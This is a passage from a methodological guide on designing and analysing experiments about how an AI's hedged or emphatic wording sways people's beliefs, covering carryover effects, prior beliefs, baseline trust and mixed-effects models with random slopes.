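Comparing the two groups' first answers gives the correct difference between the emphatic and hedged wordings, 14 − 4 = 10 points. Comparing their second answers gives 14 − 1 = 13 points, because the emphatic answer makes people wary, which weakens the effect of the hedged answer that follows it. Pooling both comparisons gives 11.5 points, which is 15% too high. Showing each wording first to half of the people doesn't remove this error, because the wariness affects only the hedged answer.

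In general, let δ be the gap in average carryover between the two orders. Here it is the carryover from the hedged answer minus that from the emphatic one, or 0 − (−3) = 3. Then

First period: τ

Second period: τ + δ

Both periods pooled: τ + δ/2

Pooling is therefore correct when δ = 0, which can happen even with carryover. If the hedged mistake also made people move 3 points less after the next answer, the second comparison would be 11 − 1 = 10, and the pooled estimate would be right.

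The gap can also be negative. In Jordan and colleagues' survey experiments, effects were about 20% smaller with repeated measurement. Carryover could produce such a reduction in a two-condition design if δ were −0.4τ.

The Williams square for the invented study reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If an emphatic mistake lowers the next response by 3 points and doesn't affect later ones, the measured difference between hedged and emphatic mistakes is about 10.5 instead of 10, because the emphatic incorrect condition never follows itself. If the wariness lasts for several trials, as it did in the betting game, the bias could be larger.

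Adding participants doesn't remove the bias from earlier trials. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.27 between a person's two responses, the 95% interval for the pooled estimate would run from about 8.5 to 14.5 with 400 people, which includes the true value of 10. With 10,000 people, it would run from about 10.9 to 12.1 and no longer include the true value.

### Why testing for carryover first doesn't work

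A natural approach is to compare the first-period and second-period estimates, then use only the first period if they differ significantly and pool both periods otherwise.

This test has little statistical power. Stable differences between people cancel in the pooled estimate but add up in the estimate of δ. In the example with 400 people, the standard error is about 1.5 points for the pooled estimate and 4 points for the gap, so the test would detect the 3-point gap only about 12% of the time.

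Liu and Zhang tested for carryover using data from the 453 people in the "welfare" experiment by Clifford and colleagues. They subtracted 0.20 points (on a three-point scale) from one group's second answers to create a large artificial gap, but the test still did not detect it. With 80% power, this sample could detect a treatment effect as small as 0.20 points from the first period alone, but the carryover test could detect only gaps of at least 0.34 points. A study big enough for a trustworthy carryover test can therefore usually detect the treatment effect from the first period, without pooling the two periods.

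Using the test to choose the analysis also makes the reported interval too narrow. In simulations based on the same experiment, a nominal 95% interval contained the true effect 92.4% of the time when δ was zero. It fell short of 95% because false alarms usually occur when the first-period estimate is unusually far from the truth, and the researcher then reports that estimate. When the gap was 0.19 points, the interval contained the true effect only 43.3% of the time, because the test often missed the gap and the researcher pooled anyway.

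Freeman had already shown in 1989 that the two-step procedure gives misleading results in clinical trials, and advised against it. Liu and Zhang extend the result to more types of data and to groups of unequal size. They recommend deciding in advance whether equal carryover is plausible, and never pooling data just because a carryover test is non-significant.

If exclusions leave more people in one order than in the other, the researcher should calculate the difference between emphatic and hedged responses within each period, then average the two differences. Subtracting the overall hedged mean from the overall emphatic mean would mix the effect of emphasis with any general change between the first answer and the second.

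### How large a gap would overturn the result

Instead of testing whether δ is zero, researchers can ask how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Let t be the pooled estimate divided by its standard error. Removing the assumed bias means subtracting δ/2 from the estimate, and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level once δ, as a multiple of the pooled estimate, reaches

2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|)

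At t = 6, the threshold is 2 × (1 − 0.327) = 1.35, so the gap would have to be 1.35 times the estimated effect. At t = 2.5, the threshold is only 0.43. In the example with 400 people, t is about 7.6 and the threshold is about 1.5, or 17 points. An emphatic mistake would have to reduce the next response by 17 points more than a hedged one, which is hard to believe when the hedged answer moves people only 4 points.

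Liu and Zhang examined 25 significant comparisons from eight papers, mostly in political science, and found an average threshold of 1.17. The estimated gaps averaged 0.35 times the size of the pooled effect, which probably overstates the true gaps because random error makes small gaps look larger. The direction of most of these effects therefore seems reliable. But few AI experiments resemble these surveys, and the trust in AI that participants learn from earlier trials could create larger gaps.

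A high threshold protects only the conclusion that an effect exists and has the right sign. The pooled estimate of 11.5 points is still too high, and so is the centre of its interval. This matters if a company needs the size of the effect to decide whether hedging is worth its drawbacks. The formula also applies only to designs that reduce to two conditions in two orders. Liu and Zhang haven't derived one for a session with 12 trials and six conditions.

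### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback until the end | Learned trust | Results may not apply to users who discover mistakes |
| Practice trials | Practice effects | A longer session, and practice answers create first impressions |
| Blocks of similar trials | Switches between framings | Each framing occupies only one part of a person's session |
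| Separate assistants | Spread of distrust | Changes the question and may require deception |
| One framing per person | Carryover between framings | Many more participants |
| First-trial analysis | All carryover | Most of the precision |
| Modelling the previous answer | Carryover from that answer | Depends on assumptions about how long effects last |

The easiest remedy is to withhold feedback on whether each answer was right, and this suits most experiments on wording. It doesn't prevent fatigue, and it resembles ordinary use only when people rarely find out whether an answer was right. A programmer who runs the AI's code learns within seconds whether it works, so an experiment on coding advice should probably include feedback.

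Practice trials let people learn the task before the measurements begin. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), for instance, participants played two practice games before the six that the researchers analysed. But if the practice trials include AI answers, participants may start the real trials with an opinion of the AI. The invented study could avoid this by having people practise using the slider on two claims shown without an AI answer.

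Grouping answers into blocks by framing means that people rarely switch between framings. If six hedged and six plain answers appear in random order, the wording changes about six times on average, but in blocks it changes only once. Half of the participants should start with the hedged block and half with the plain block, and a short break between blocks might help. But one block still follows the other, so the design has the same potential for bias as Liu and Zhang's two periods. Blocks also make the AI seem to change its manner suddenly.

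Using separate assistants might confine participants' distrust to the one that made the mistake. The betting game offers some indirect support, since bets fell less on the topic without mistakes, but they did fall. If each assistant has its own wording, the experiment compares a consistently hedging assistant with a consistently emphatic one and doesn't show how a hedge affects a single answer. The researcher should also rotate the assistants' names across wordings, and would have to use different systems to avoid lying about which assistant wrote each answer.

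Giving each person only one framing rules out carryover between framings. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* placed each of its 210 participants in only one of five conditions, but the two conditions with hedges hedged only some of the AI's messages, so people in them could still compare hedged messages with unhedged ones. Participants in every condition also judged a series of messages, so they could become tired or learn to trust or distrust the AI.

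First-trial analysis uses only each participant's first response, which no earlier trial can have affected. If 300 people take part in the invented study, about 100 start with a hedged answer and 100 with a plain one. The margin of error for the difference is about 7 points, compared with 1.7 using all the trials. Estimates this imprecise can be hard to interpret. In the first conversations of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the AI persuaded 81% of people when it argued for a true answer and 61% when it argued for a false one (p = 0.08). In the final conversations, the figures were 76% and 82%. The reversal could come from trust learned in earlier conversations, differences between the questions, or chance.

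Researchers can keep all the trials by including the wording and correctness of the previous AI answer in the analysis of each response. They may also include the number of wrong answers so far, because distrust can last longer than one trial. The order of the trials is random, so the estimated effects of these features have a causal interpretation. This doesn't apply to participants' earlier reactions, which aren't randomised. In the betting game, people's average previous bet was the best predictor of their next one, but this may just mean that some people always bet more than others.

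*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) identified 3,122 apparent "obvious mistakes", about 5% of all responses, in which the AI contradicted a participant who was at least 90% sure and the participant hardly moved. In the raw data, people moved less on the task that followed. After adjustment for differences between participants, rounds and starting beliefs, movement towards the AI was only 0.7 percentage points lower (p = 0.02), and two other measures showed no clear drop. Much of the raw difference probably came from people who rarely moved at all.

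In the invented study, the researcher should withhold feedback until the debriefing, use practice trials without AI answers, and keep the balanced order. The main analysis can use all 12 trials and include effects of the previous answer and the trial number, both specified in advance. The researcher should report the first-trial estimate next to the main result, whatever its value, and shouldn't use that estimate to decide which analysis to present.

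## Handling prior beliefs and baseline trust

Before they read any AI answers, some participants already believe that the Mekong is longer than the Danube, and some trust AI more than others do. Random assignment keeps these differences from favouring one wording, but they still limit how much an answer can change people's beliefs, and they can make wrong answers look more persuasive than right ones.

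### Room to move

People whose beliefs start near the end of the scale that the AI's answer supports can't move much further towards it. If an answer closes a fifth of the remaining distance, it moves a person who is 10 points away by 2 points and a person who is 80 points away by 16. The answer may be equally convincing to both, but the second person's belief shift is eight times as large.

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought the AI disagreed with them moved 25 points further than those who thought it agreed, with the other measured factors held constant. That is more than four times the largest effect of framing. The choice of framing also made much more difference for people whose first rating was within 25 points of the midpoint than for people with stronger views.

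People who held a strong view and agreed with the AI had fewer than 25 points of the scale left to move toward its answer, so no framing could have moved them far. People with firm views may also pay less attention to wording. Comparing the framings only among those who held a strong view and disagreed with the AI, who had more than 75 points left, would show whether conviction itself weakens the effect.

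The weight of advice has a similar problem because its formula divides by zero when someone's initial estimate already matches the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, participants made their own estimates before seeing the AI's. The researchers excluded cases in which the two matched, so the average weight of 0.51 describes only cases in which they differed.

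The researcher should look at the spread of the pilot ratings as well as the share of participants who judge each claim correctly, and prefer claims that leave most people unsure. The invented study chooses claims that about half of pilot participants judge correctly, but this doesn't guarantee that their ratings have room to move, because half might rate a claim 5 and the other half 95.

### Why extreme ratings drift back

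A slider rating combines a fairly stable view with some momentary noise, such as a careless drag of the mouse. Ratings of 95 come disproportionately from people whose noise happened to be upward. When the same people rate the claim again, their noise is different, and the average falls even if nobody has told them anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the two sets of ratings have the same average m and the same spread, and the correlation between them is r, a straight-line prediction gives

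Expected second rating = m + r × (first rating − m)

Suppose m is 50, r is 0.8, and the AI says the claim is true. The third column below gives invented averages for people who read the AI's answer.

| First rating | Second rating without AI | Second rating with AI | Belief shift | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 30 | +20 | +12 |
| 40 | 42 | 56 | +16 | +14 |
| 90 | 82 | 88 | −2 | +6 |

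The AI's answer raised ratings by 6 points among people who started at 90. They seem to have moved slightly against the AI because they ended at 88, but they would have fallen to 82 without the answer. People who started at 10 rose by 20 points, but 8 of those points would have occurred without the answer, so its effect was 12 points.

The second column has to come from people who rate the claims twice without seeing an AI answer. In the invented study, 60 extra participants could do this for all 12 claims, which would give 720 pairs of ratings without disturbing the six lists. They should see the same screens as the other participants and wait about as long between ratings. Among people with similar first ratings, the researcher can then subtract the extra participants' average change from the other participants' average change. A single overall average isn't enough, because upward and downward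 drift can cancel out.

Drift cancels out when comparing hedged and plain answers, but it matters when the researcher sorts people by their first rating. RAIR, for example, uses only people who were wrong at first, and some of them would have crossed the midpoint without the AI. If 8% of initially wrong people cross it in the group without AI, a RAIR of 40% overstates the AI's influence by 8 points.

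Showing people their first setting, as Wu and colleagues did, probably reduces drift, but it may also encourage people to keep that setting.

### Should people answer before they see the AI's answer?

Most measures of influence require participants to give an answer before they see the AI's, though Kim and colleagues did without this first answer by comparing final answers. Asking for a first answer changes how people behave, so researchers have to decide whether knowing the starting point is worth that change.

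Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, argue that asking participants to answer alone first makes an online experiment more realistic in one respect. Paid participants have little stake in the questions, so if the AI's answer appears at once, they may copy it more readily than someone who has already started on a problem would. The study's 400 participants answered alone first and could earn a bonus for both answers, which gave them a reason to take the first one seriously.

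A person's first answer also shows whether numerical advice was good for them. One task was to estimate the number of jellybeans in a jar that held 856. Advice of 600 would be wrong, but it would help someone who had guessed 300 and harm someone who had guessed 800.

Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's may reduce the AI's influence, because people may defend an answer they have committed to and feel less need for help with a question they have already worked on. Asking first is also unlike much ordinary use, since someone who reads an AI summary above search results often has no view yet.

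Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran an early test of this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group marked it as present 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

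That gap is uncertain, because each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. The AI's flags allow a sharper test, since a red triangle appeared next to a finding only if the AI's confidence was at least 60%. At that threshold, the chance that a radiologist marked the finding jumped by 24 points among those who saw the AI from the start and by 11 points among those who answered first (p < 0.01).

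Those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. In 47 of those changes, they marked a finding that they had missed and the AI had flagged. The AI flagged about 11% of all findings, or roughly 1,160 for these eight people, so seeing its flags raised the share of flagged findings they marked by about 4 points, from 61% to 65%. If the other group would also have marked 61% without help, seeing the flags from the start raised their share by 10 points. The groups are too small for a precise comparison, but a study that always asks people to answer before they see the AI's answer could easily miss half of the AI's influence.

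In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI's advice appeared either immediately or only after a person made a first decision that contradicted it. People followed the delayed advice less, even when it was right, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Timing may not be the whole cause, because the delayed advice also signaled that the AI disagreed with the person's first decision.

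Other experiments found benefits from asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) cites earlier work in which this made decisions more accurate and reduced over-reliance. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts scored arousals, or brief awakenings during sleep. Their accuracy on count-based measures improved more when they used the AI as a later check, although many preferred to have it from the start.

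Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave people two well-known puzzles that tempt most of them into a wrong answer. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start solved 48.8%, while those who had a chance to answer before using it solved 66.7%. The 95% interval for the difference is about 2 to 34 percentage points.

Much of this gap may come from who saw the advice, rather than from answering first making people more receptive to it. Participants had to click on a prompt to see ChatGPT's answer, which was always right. The 41 people with access from the start used only 26 prompts in total, so at least 15 of them never consulted it, while the 39 who answered first used 52. The researchers also excluded 17 people for inconsistencies, such as reporting that they had used ChatGPT when they had opened no prompt. Excluding them could have made the groups less comparable.

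None of these comparisons changes timing alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports an experiment in which 552 American adults practised checking health claims, some seeing the AI's answer before the evidence and others after it. The paper acknowledges that the groups also differed in whether people committed to an answer, could revise it and received feedback. To isolate the effect of commitment, a researcher could have two groups think about each claim for 15 seconds before the AI's answer appears, and ask only one group to record a rating.

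A researcher can also randomise the first rating itself. The Solomon four-group design, a classic arrangement in psychology, crosses it with the treatment. Here are invented final ratings for claims that the AI calls true:

| | No AI answer | AI answer | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a first rating | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| Without a first rating | 50 | 68 | 18 |

In this example, asking participants to rate their belief first reduces the AI's influence by 6 points. The invented study should still ask, because belief shift is its main outcome and it compares wordings under the same procedure. But a random quarter of participants could skip the first rating. If the gap in final ratings between hedged and plain answers is similar for this group and everyone else, asking first probably doesn't distort the effect of hedging.

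Researchers can also collect the first ratings days earlier, mixed with ratings of unrelated claims. People would feel less bound by answers they barely remember, though some would look up the truth in the meantime.

### People who have no view

Asking people for a first rating can also create an opinion they didn't have. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 853 people who could decline to give a judgement. They declined about 35% of the time without AI advice and about 1% with it. When money was at stake, they declined 39% of the time without advice and 7% with it.

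If the slider can't be set to 50, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment, people without a view have to pick a side. Suppose that 35 of 100 participants have no view and split evenly, while 40 really agree with the AI and 25 really disagree. On average, 42.5 participants will appear to disagree. If everyone without a view then follows the AI, and so do 5 of the 25 who really disagree, the switch fraction is 22.5 ÷ 42.5 = 53%, even though only 20% of those who really disagreed changed their answer.

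Palod and colleagues avoided some of this by asking people how familiar each problem was. Only people who said they immediately knew the answer gave one before seeing the AI's. This spares the others a pointless guess, but people who know more then also follow a different procedure, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of knowing more from the effect of having already committed to an answer. In the invented study, everyone could set the slider and then tick a box if they were only guessing. The researcher could report the switch fraction with and without the guesses.

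### When wrong answers match what people already think

Participants agreed with Theta's bare answers more often when the answers were wrong (78.2%) than when they were right (67.2%), because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

A simple model shows how much this can explain. Let q be the share of people who would choose the right answer without help, and s the share of people who disagree with the AI at first but then adopt its answer. If people who already agree with the AI never leave it, then

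Agreement with a right answer = q + s × (1 − q)

Agreement with a wrong answer = (1 − q) + s × q

With q = 0.4 and s = 0.45, agreement is 67% for right answers and 78% for wrong ones, almost exactly as in the experiment. In this model, people are equally likely to give up their own view whether the answer is right or wrong. Agreement with wrong answers is higher because more people held the wrong view to begin with.

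If q was 40% throughout, the same formulas give the share of people with a different first view who adopted each kind of answer:

| Theta's response | Adopted when right | Adopted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45% | 46% |
| Answer with sources | 56% | 21% |
| Answer with explanation | 64% | 57% |
| Answer with both | 67% | 42% |

By this estimate, sources helped people considerably. The low values of d′ calculated earlier for the same responses partly reflect the choice of questions, and they make participants look less discerning than they may have been. But the table depends on a guess about q. If q were 35%, people would have adopted 50% of the right answers shown without sources and 38% of the wrong ones, whereas at 45% the figures would be 40% and 52%. Recording participants' own answers before they saw the AI's would have removed the need to guess.

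Prior agreement also makes Wu and colleagues' comparison of factual and opinion tasks harder to interpret. The AI's answer differed from the person's first answer in only 36.7% of factual trials, compared with 50% of opinion trials.

People moved about 25 points further when they thought the AI disagreed with them, so this difference of 13.3 percentage points in perceived agreement would lower the average shift for facts by roughly 3.4 points. The observed shift was still 4.5 points larger for facts, and the gap was 6.6 points in the regression, which adjusts for perceived agreement. Unequal agreement therefore probably hid part of the gap between the tasks instead of creating it. The adjustment isn't fully reliable, though, because participants reported which side the AI took only after reading its answer.

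### Three remedies for unequal agreement

One remedy is to choose the AI's side after the participant has answered, as Wu and colleagues did for opinions. With factual questions, this makes the AI's accuracy depend on the participant's knowledge. If the AI always disagrees about true-or-false claims, someone who gets 9 of 12 claims right would read nine wrong answers, and so would have more reason to distrust the AI than someone who gets 4 right and reads only four.

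In their experiment on financial advice, Wolczynski and colleagues included some scenarios with more than one sound option, so the AI could recommend something other than the participant's first choice without giving bad advice. This let them measure acceptance under similar conditions for people who had chosen well and people who had chosen badly. This method doesn't work for studying how people respond to wrong answers.

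Stratifying means analysing trials separately according to whether the participant's first answer matched the AI's. Analysing only the trials where the two differed, as RAIR and RSR do, excludes cases where participants already agreed with the AI before seeing its answer. Those cases inflated the figures for Theta's wrong answers.

With two-sided claims, however, stratifying can't make the remaining people comparable, because participants who disagree with a right answer must be wrong and those who disagree with a wrong answer must be right. People who are right tend to know more and feel surer, so they may resist the AI for reasons unrelated to the quality of its answer.

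The third remedy is to balance the claims by pilot accuracy. A claim that 40% of people judge correctly can offset one that 60% judge correctly. When q averages 50%, right and wrong answers start with equal support, and in the model above they end with equal agreement unless people treat them differently. Balancing suits the invented study best because the researcher can do it before assigning claims to the six lists. A stratified analysis can then serve as a check.

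### Confidence in the first answer

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured how strongly initial confidence predicts resistance to an AI. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI's answer. In the 206 trials where the two answers differed, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% when it was 5. The odds of adoption fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence (95% interval 25% to 55%).

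The association is strong, but the analysis was exploratory and nobody assigned confidence at random. Harder puzzles may have made students both less confident and more willing to accept help, and some students may be both confident and stubborn by temperament.

The design also affected which students contributed data on which puzzles. Students worked through two blocks of up to eight puzzles, and each block ended after the fourth disagreement with the AI. This guaranteed enough disagreements to study, but students who often disagreed never reached the last puzzles, so the data on those puzzles came mostly from students who had tended to agree with the AI. A fixed number of puzzles would have avoided this but made the session longer for some students.

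Disagreements are also an unusual sample of an AI's answers. When a person and an AI agree, they are often both right, so excluding agreements removes many of the AI's correct answers. The interface told students that the AI had been about 76% accurate in the past, but the published percentages imply that it was right in only 108 of these 206 trials, or 52%. A participant who remembered the 76% would have expected too much of the AI in these trials.

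Differences in confidence can also make people seem able to tell right AI answers from wrong ones when they can't. Suppose people adopt an AI answer that conflicts with their own 75% of the time when unsure and 40% when sure, whether the AI is right or wrong. If 70% of people with a wrong first answer are unsure, compared with 30% of people with a right one, they will adopt 64.5% of the right advice and 50.5% of the wrong advice. This 14-point gap comes entirely from people's sense of what they know, which is useful but isn't an ability to judge the AI's answers.

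To tell the two apart, the researcher should compare right and wrong advice among people with similar initial confidence. In the invented study, the researcher can measure confidence by the distance between the first rating and the midpoint, without asking an extra question.

### What a within-subjects design does to differences in trust

A person's baseline trust can affect both how far AI answers move them in general and how much the wording matters. We can write each participant's response as

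Response = a + b × framing

where framing is 0 for a plain answer and 1 for a hedged one. Suppose a trusting participant has a = 20 and b = −2, and so moves 20 points after plain answers and 18 after hedged ones. A wary participant has a = 8 and b = −8, and so moves 8 points and 0. Subtracting each person's plain response from their hedged one removes a and leaves effects of −2 and −8.

The average effect of hedging depends on what share of participants are trusting. Hedging reduces movement by 5 points on average if half of the sample is trusting, but by only 2.4 points if 94% is.

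Wu and colleagues chose a within-subjects design partly to reduce the influence of baseline trust. This design accounts for differences in people's baselines, but not for differences in how strongly they respond to confident wording. Of their 304 participants, 94.1% reported at least moderate trust in AI, leaving about 18 with less. The study may therefore provide little evidence about how confident wording affects people who distrust AI.

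The article is also inconsistent about whether the researchers measured trust. Their opening survey asked about general trust in AI, but in the limitations section they write that they did not measure participants' tendency to trust or rely on AI support. They may have considered the survey question too general to count. The published regressions don't include the answers to that question, so they can't show whether trust changed the effect of wording.

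### Measuring trust

Researchers usually ask people to rate statements such as "I can generally rely on what AI systems tell me" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Several statements are better than one, because averaging them reduces the noise in each. This matters for testing whether trust changes the effect of a framing, since noise in the trust score shrinks the estimated relationship:

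Expected estimate = true slope × reliability of the trust score

In the example of the two participants, suppose the trusting one scores 6 on trust and the wary one scores 2. The effect of hedging differs by 6 points between them and their trust scores differ by 4, so the effect changes by 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 points for each point of trust. If trust is measured with a single statement that has a reliability of 0.4, the expected estimate is 0.6. Five such statements have a combined reliability of 0.77 by the Spearman–Brown formula, which raises the expected estimate to about 1.2.

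Experience with AI and knowledge of how it works are both different from trust. For example, a frequent user may trust an AI less because they have seen it fail. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used a background survey to measure prior use and AI literacy.

It can help to ask participants for a numerical expectation, such as how many of the 12 answers they think will be correct. This number is easier to interpret than a 5 on a trust scale, and the researcher can compare it with the AI's actual accuracy. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), a study of deepfake detection, used a computational model to link people's willingness to agree with an AI to their expectations of its ability.

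### Asking about trust before or after

Asking about trust at the start may make people wary or reveal what the study is about. Because everyone gets the question, it doesn't bias the comparison between wordings, but it could make all the AI answers less influential. Palod and colleagues avoided this by asking about overall trust at the end.

A rating collected at the end of a study partly reflects what happened during it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) asked people how confident they were in themselves and in generative AI, both before and after a task. Both kinds of confidence rose more among people who received AI advice than among those who didn't. They also rose more among people who relied more on the advice, whatever their initial confidence.

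Trust measured at the end of an experiment reflects both a participant's general disposition and their reaction to the answers. In the invented study, a participant who found the hedges honest might follow hedged answers readily and then report high trust. A researcher might then conclude that hedging barely reduces influence among trusting people, when the reaction to hedging had produced the trust.

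The best time to measure baseline trust in AI is before the experiment, ideally in a separate screening survey a few days earlier. If that isn't possible, the statements about trust in AI can go into the opening questionnaire among similar ones about search engines, newspapers and doctors. The researcher may ask again at the end to see how trust changed, but should use only the first score as the baseline.

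### Trust as a covariate or a moderator

Trust helps explain why some people move more than others overall. In a between-subjects experiment, including trust as a covariate multiplies the unexplained variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between trust and the outcome. At r = 0.3 this is a 9% reduction, which improves precision about as much as recruiting 10% more people. In a within-subjects experiment, the covariate adds almost nothing to the precision of the framing effect, because a has already cancelled.

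When trust is treated as a moderator, it predicts b. The analysis includes an interaction between trust and framing to estimate how much the effect of hedging changes with each point of trust. This interaction is worth estimating in either design, though it is harder to estimate than the average effect.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Participants received guidance that was right only half the time and was labelled as coming from either humans or AI. People with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart when the guidance had the AI label. The researchers found no such pattern with the human label, which makes it less likely that these people were just poor judges of faces.

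Trust can also go with better results. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people with more trust in automation gained more from an AI's help in matching faces. The two findings are compatible if trusting people follow an AI more, which helps when it is usually right and hurts when it is right half the time. A researcher who tests trust as a moderator should therefore analyze the AI's right and wrong answers separately.

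If trusting and wary participants respond differently, that doesn't show that raising someone's trust would change how they respond, because the two groups also differ in age, experience and much else. The limits of the response scale can also make trust appear to moderate the effect of emphasis. If trusting participants already move almost to the end of the scale after a plain answer, emphasis can't move them much further, however they feel about it.

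With 300 participants, the invented study could only roughly measure how trust moderates the effect of hedging. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin of error for the change in hedging's effect per point of trust is about 1.4 points. That is larger than the estimate of about 1.2 expected from the five-statement scale in the example above. The researcher should therefore call this analysis exploratory.

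Recruiting people with a wider range of trust would help more than lengthening the questionnaire. The researcher could use the screening survey to find people with low trust and invite more of them than a normal sample would contain. If the standard deviation of trust rose from 1.2 to 2, the margin would fall to about 0.9 points. The researcher would then have to weight each trust level back to its usual share of users before reporting an average effect of hedging for ordinary users.

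## Analysing the data and setting the sample size

With 300 participants and 12 claims, the invented study produces 3,600 belief shifts. These shifts aren't independent, because 12 come from each person and 300 concern each claim. Researchers usually handle this with a mixed-effects model, a regression that also estimates how much people and claims differ from one another.

### The model, term by term

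For one person judging one claim, the model is

Shift = β₀ + β₁ × hedged + β₂ × emphatic + β₃ × wrong + β₄ × hedged × wrong + β₅ × emphatic × wrong + β₆ × trial + person + claim + error

Here "hedged" is 1 for a hedged answer and 0 for any other, and "emphatic" works the same way, so plain answers are the baseline. "Wrong" is ½ for an incorrect answer and −½ for a correct one. "Trial" is the trial number minus 6.5, which puts zero at the middle of the session. Terms for the previous answer's wording and correctness, which help with carryover, can go in beside it. The invented results give these values:

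| Term | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | 14 | Average movement after plain answers |
| β₁ | −6 | Effect of hedging, averaged over correct and incorrect answers |
| β₂ | 1.5 | Effect of emphasis, averaged in the same way |
| β₃ | −4 | Difference between incorrect and correct plain answers |
| β₄ | −4 | Extra effect of hedging on incorrect answers compared with correct ones |
| β₅ | 1 | Extra effect of emphasis on incorrect answers |
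| β₆ | 0 | Change in movement per trial |

For a hedged incorrect answer, the model predicts 14 − 6 − 2 − 2 = 4 points. The researcher wants to know whether hedging protects people from incorrect answers in particular, so β₄ is the most important term.

The coding of "wrong" is easy to overlook, but it changes what β₁ means. If "wrong" were 0 for correct answers and 1 for incorrect ones, β₁ would be the effect of hedging on correct answers only, which is −4 instead of −6. The software would still print it in the same row under the same name. Kim and colleagues used this kind of coding, so their "main effect" of explanations is the effect for correct answers without sources. They explain this when they report it, but many papers don't.

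The person and claim terms each have two parts, a random intercept and a random slope. For example, a trusting participant might move 20 points after plain answers and 18 after hedged ones, while a wary one moves 8 and 0. On average, the two move 14 points after plain answers and 5 fewer after hedged ones. The trusting participant moves 6 points more than average after plain answers (an intercept of +6) and loses 3 points fewer to hedging (a slope of +3). The wary participant has an intercept of −6 and a slope of −3. Claims have intercepts and slopes too, since some claims move everyone further and hedging may matter more for some than for others. The model estimates how widely these intercepts and slopes vary, usually assuming that they are normally distributed.

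In the notation of lme4, a widely used package for the statistics program R, the full model is

`shift ~ (hedged + emphatic) * wrong + trial + ((hedged + emphatic) * wrong | person) + ((hedged + emphatic) * wrong | claim)`

Replacing the last two bracketed terms with `(1 | person)` and `(1 | claim)` would keep the random intercepts but drop all the random slopes.

### What goes wrong without random slopes

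Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, use a cat food example to explain the problem with leaving out random slopes. A manufacturer feeds seven cats two recipes a day for 28 days and weighs what they eat at all 56 meals. A random intercept accounts for some cats eating more of everything. But if each cat also has a favourite recipe, the experiment has only seven cats' preferences to generalise from, and a model without random slopes greatly overstates the evidence from the 56 meals.

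Barr and colleagues simulated experiments with 24 people in which the treatment had no average effect, so a test at the 5% level should find an effect 5% of the time. Models with only random intercepts found one 44% of the time with 12 items and 50% of the time with 24 items. Models with random slopes found one about 6% of the time.

Those rates are probably higher than in most AI experiments, because the simulated slopes varied about as much as the noise between trials. In the invented study, belief shift has a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.27 between a person's judgements, which leaves about 21 points of noise. Suppose the effect of hedging varies with a standard deviation of 6 points between people and 6 between claims. With 300 people and 12 claims, leaving out only the slopes for people would barely raise the false-positive rate above 5%, because differences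 between people average out fairly well over 300 of them. Leaving out the slopes for claims as well would raise it to about 38%, because 12 claims are too few for their differences to average out.

The studies by Wu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues used only random intercepts. So did six of the 20 articles with mixed models that Barr and colleagues found in one psycholinguistics journal, and another six didn't describe their random effects.

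The omission probably does little harm in Wu and colleagues' study, because it used 240 claims. High confidence increased belief shift by 3.42 points, with a standard error of 1.16. If the effect had a standard deviation of 6 points between people and 6 points between claims, the standard error should be about 1.27, and the result would still be clear. Both standard deviations would have to be around 15 points to overturn it.

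Kim and colleagues' study is more vulnerable to variation between questions because it used only 12. Its most interesting result, a 16.2-point difference between the effects of sources on correct and incorrect answers, has a standard error of about 5 points. If that difference varied between questions with a standard deviation of around 20 points, it would no longer be statistically clear. I would not rule out that much variation for yes-or-no answers, where a source that states the answer outright should help far more than one that only discusses the topic.

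### How many slopes to include

The full model has six effects that can vary between claims (the intercept and five slopes), so it must estimate 6 × 7 ÷ 2 = 21 variances and correlations. Twelve claims are too few to estimate these, and the software will often fail to find a solution.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, replied to Barr and colleagues that protection against false positives has to be weighed against the power lost when a model is too complex. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a model can be simplified without going back to intercepts alone. Dropping the correlations between intercepts and slopes left the false-positive rate at about 6% in Barr and colleagues' simulations, and would reduce the 21 quantities to six.

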